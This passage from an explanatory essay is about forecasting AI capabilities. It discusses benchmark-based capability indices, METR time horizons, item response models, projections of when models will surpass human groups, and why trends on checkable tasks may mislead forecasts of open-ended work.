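Factors and components both predicted performance better than size on every task, so a model's results on other tests are very useful for forecasting. The choice between factors and components matters much less. Factors did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 percent of it came from the schedule task. All three methods made larger errors on the top models than on the weaker models Kearns used to fit them, so forecasts for models stronger than the current best may also be less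 accurate.

This test is fairly easy in one respect, because all 19 tasks come from the same collection. A "new" task therefore resembles the others more than an office job resembles a math exam.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The best models soon get nearly perfect scores on a benchmark, and older models often score close to zero on its replacement. So two models released years apart may have no useful test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now builds from 41 benchmarks, compares them through the models released in between.

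For example, suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy test and a new model scores 50 percent on a hard one. A third model scores 88 percent on the easy test and 27 percent on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, the item response equation puts the third model 2 units above the easy test and 1 unit below the hard test. The new model is therefore 3 units above the old one, although they never took the same test.

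*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. On that scale, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's current index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

To make the scores easier to interpret, the researchers compared them with time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes about half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The capability scores explained 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the typical single benchmark explained 62 percent. The fitted formula was:

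time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

GPT-5's score of 2.65 corresponds to a horizon of about three hours. Extending the paper's trend to November 2026 gives a score of about 3.35 and a horizon of about 40 hours. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. That is decent for such a simple forecast, although METR had by then switched to new, harder tasks.

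The researchers also checked what their method would have forecast in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. It would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They chose this date because it was the worst case for the method, so the small error is encouraging. But they forecast an average score over many benchmarks, which can be accurate even when forecasts for particular tasks are not.

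### What a second ability adds

Suppose model A has a knowledge score of 2 and a reasoning score of 0, while model B scores 1 on both. Their totals are equal, so a forecaster who sees only the total has to give them the same chance on every task. Now suppose a new task has a weight of 0.2 on knowledge and 1.0 on reasoning, and a difficulty of 0.5:

| Model | Weighted sum minus difficulty | Expected success |
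|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 × 2 + 1.0 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 48% |
| B | 0.2 × 1 + 1.0 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.7 | 67% |

If the weights were reversed, A would succeed about 82 percent of the time and B would still succeed 67 percent of the time.

The same problem affects forecasts of future models. Suppose the next version of A gains one unit in total. Expected success on the original task rises from 48 to 52 percent if the whole unit is knowledge, and to 71 percent if it is all reasoning. A forecaster who sees only the trend in the total can't distinguish these cases, and so also needs to know what the developer is working on.

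A second score adds nothing if every model has the same mix of abilities, because either score can then be worked out from the overall score. It also adds little if the new task needs the same mix as the benchmarks in the index. Real models differ somewhat. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a software benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted at working out where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI therefore publishes separate indices for math, software and cybersecurity, and notes that a specialized model may get a low general score even if it is very capable in its field. ADeLe's more detailed profiles, which cover 18 abilities, also predicted individual answers well on unfamiliar tasks.

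Adding abilities to a profile does not always improve forecasts, because each ability needs its own data. If only two or three tests measure an ability, a forecaster may do better with the general score, which uses every test.

### When will models pass people?

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used its four-ability scale to project when the best language models will pass different groups of people. It took the models that set a new record on each ability and extended the last year and a half of progress in a straight line. The table shows the results of the ten runs from late August 2026.

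| Ability | Six of the ten runs | The other four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Past average adults; level with experts by spring 2027 and past top performers by mid-2028 | Still below average adults |
| Agentic capabilities | Level with skilled generalists around August 2026; past committees of experts by mid-2027 | Past every human group soon |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Already past every human group | Almost the same |

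The lab made no projection for its fourth ability, legacy question answering.

The projected dates are very uncertain. In the six main runs, their 95 percent intervals span several years, though all end by 2035. In the other four runs, the interval for fluid intelligence is fairly narrow, but the intervals for the other abilities are very wide. Both sets of runs fit the existing scores equally well. The lab has not yet tested the method by fitting it to older data and checking its forecasts against later models.

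Days after the lab published these dates, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games using OpenAI's own memory system. If the games measured the same ability as the lab's fluid axis, the projection that models would not match experts until 2027 would already look too slow.

However, the axis uses the two older ARC benchmarks and VPCT, the test of visual physics, and doesn't include ARC-AGI-3. The human baseline for the games also didn't come from experts. So the result doesn't refute the projection, but it does show that one set of "fluid" tests can be a poor guide to when models will master another.

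Later scores on the grid puzzles are more directly relevant. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November, while the average human test-taker in the lab's data scored 60 percent. That result makes it harder to believe the four runs that put the best models below average adults, unless the remaining gap is mostly in visual physics.

### How a good trend can mislead

Benchmark designers usually discard tasks that are already easy for current models, so a new test emphasizes the models' weaknesses. If developers then work on those weaknesses, progress on the test will look faster than progress in general. Early on, though, forecasters can underestimate progress on a new test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores are in the flat part of the curve near zero. A forecaster who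 relied on those estimates would expect the benchmarks to stay difficult for longer than they do.

At the other end of the curve, tests run out of hard questions. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

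In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra describes how this affected a forecast. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance of landing between 15 and 40 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6's measured horizon of 12 hours made that prediction seem much too low. Yet METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original prediction. Either progress slowed after the spring, or the March estimate was too high because the old tasks could no longer measure the best models, or the new tasks are harder in ways that their length doesn't capture.

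A change of harness can also make a forecast wrong, since changing only the harness moved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. A forecast that a model will pass 90 percent by some date is therefore incomplete if it leaves out the harness.

A new training method can change how abilities relate to each other, so correlations among older models may not hold for newer ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It adds that the speedup may not extend to work that is hard to check, because most of these measures concern programming and math. A forecaster who applies the faster trend to every kind of task is assuming that the old correlations still hold.

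The speedup might also be partly an artifact of how it is measured. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that benchmark designers turned to math, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest, at about the same time. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, benchmarks released since 2024 also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's original suite similarly joins very short tasks to longer ones, so both measures could be distorted in the same way.

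The timing is inconclusive. *Rosetta Stone* finds that the best-fitting date for a change in the trend is April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Its method also detected a speedup in 38 percent of simulated datasets that did not contain one. However, METR's latest trend is at least as steep on its new tasks as on its old ones, which would be surprising if the faster pace came only from a flaw in the old tasks.

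### Scales without natural units

Extending a trend also requires a scale on which equal steps mean the same thing, and capability scales have no natural units of this kind. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the horizon, this step was larger than all the progress in AI before it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a doubling of the horizon once corresponded to about 5 points, the same step would be only about 6 or 7 points.

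The choice of scale can change a forecast by years. Suppose the best time horizon rises from 10 to 20 hours in four months, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. That will take another 56 months if the horizon keeps gaining 10 hours every four months, but only 12 if it keeps doubling.

Past data can favor one of these trends, and time horizons have kept doubling for years. But the data can't show that either scale measures "true" capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that the index's equal steps come from assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently.

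This is a serious problem for claims such as "progress has doubled in speed", but less so for predictions about a particular test. A prediction that a model will solve 90 percent of a fixed set of problems by next June can be clearly checked, whatever units are used to measure capability.

### Task length as an alternative

Time horizons are also a rival explanation of why models succeed at some tasks and fail at others. On this view, what matters most is how long a task takes a person, and the balance of knowledge and reasoning matters less. METR's equation is another item response model:

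chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^slope)

A model with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1 would complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. Task length could matter because longer tasks have more steps, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result.

Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. This rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out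 that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the doubling time too.

A horizon depends on whose time the researchers measure, because people who differ in skill take different amounts of time on the same task. METR's own staff did some of its maintenance tasks about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to provide the human times.

Task length works well for forecasting within software, but it doesn't explain differences between fields. A typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds, yet language models failed most of these puzzles for years while learning to do much longer programming tasks. Recent models still make visual mistakes on questions that people find easy. A capability profile can show such weaknesses, which a single time horizon averages over or leaves out.

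### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Differences in how easily a computer can check answers may also explain the unevenness. In reinforcement learning, a program can supply millions of rewards for math problems or code. Rewarding a good choice of research topic is much harder, because people may disagree about it and the results may take years. If so, models should improve fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

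METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. One was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on coding and optimization tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people the team had tested.

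*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. A forecaster who accepts this should not use progress in math to predict progress in, say, management. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects on society more than capability will, so even an accurate forecast of benchmark scores could predict those effects poorly.

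The division between checkable and open-ended work differs from the one between stored knowledge and novel reasoning. Proving a theorem and judging a philosophical argument both take reasoning, but a computer can check only the proof. A task such as designing a new test is both unfamiliar and open-ended, so either trait could explain poor results on it. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are more informative because they are unfamiliar but easy to check. Models' rapid progress on them suggests that checkability better predicts where models will improve quickly.

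How easily answers can be checked does not fully predict how fast models improve. A computer can easily check answers about simple pictures, yet models have improved more slowly on those than on math. METR also found that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score. The gap between easily checked and open-ended work may therefore be partly a delay, with open-ended work improving later or more slowly, but one update is too little evidence to say how long the delay is.

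### What forecasters should expect

How much a forecaster can rely on a single score depends on whether abilities are deeply shared or each needs its own training. Epoch AI described these two possibilities as the "deep" and "contingent" worlds.

| Situation | If abilities are deeply shared | If each must be trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| A new test in a field that developers have ignored | Models score about as well as their general score predicts | Models score lower, and improve once developers work on the field |
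| A better training method for math and code | Open-ended work improves too | The gap with open-ended work widens |
| The most useful evidence about the future | Training compute and the trend in general capability | Developers' spending, and which tasks they can turn into training material |
| A single weak spot in a profile | It closes as general capability rises | It can last for years or close within months |

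Since the evidence points to a mixture, the right method depends on what is being forecast. For a new benchmark in math or programming, a general score is likely to give a good forecast, because the index contains many similar tests. For a task unlike anything in the index, such as running a small company, the forecaster should start from the general score but allow for a much wider range of outcomes. A profile can then narrow that range if it covers the abilities the task needs.

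Forecasters could compare general scores with profiles by publishing a forecast from each before a new model is released. Ideally, both forecasts would be for the kind of unusual, uncontaminated benchmark that Epoch AI proposed.

If abilities mostly need separate training, a low score is weak evidence of how long a weakness will last. In March 2026, the best models scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and extending a straight line through the scores would have put success many years away. Within six months, Astra passed 60 percent in a very similar harness. A weakness that no developer has a reason to fix could just as easily last longer than any forecast based on the general trend.
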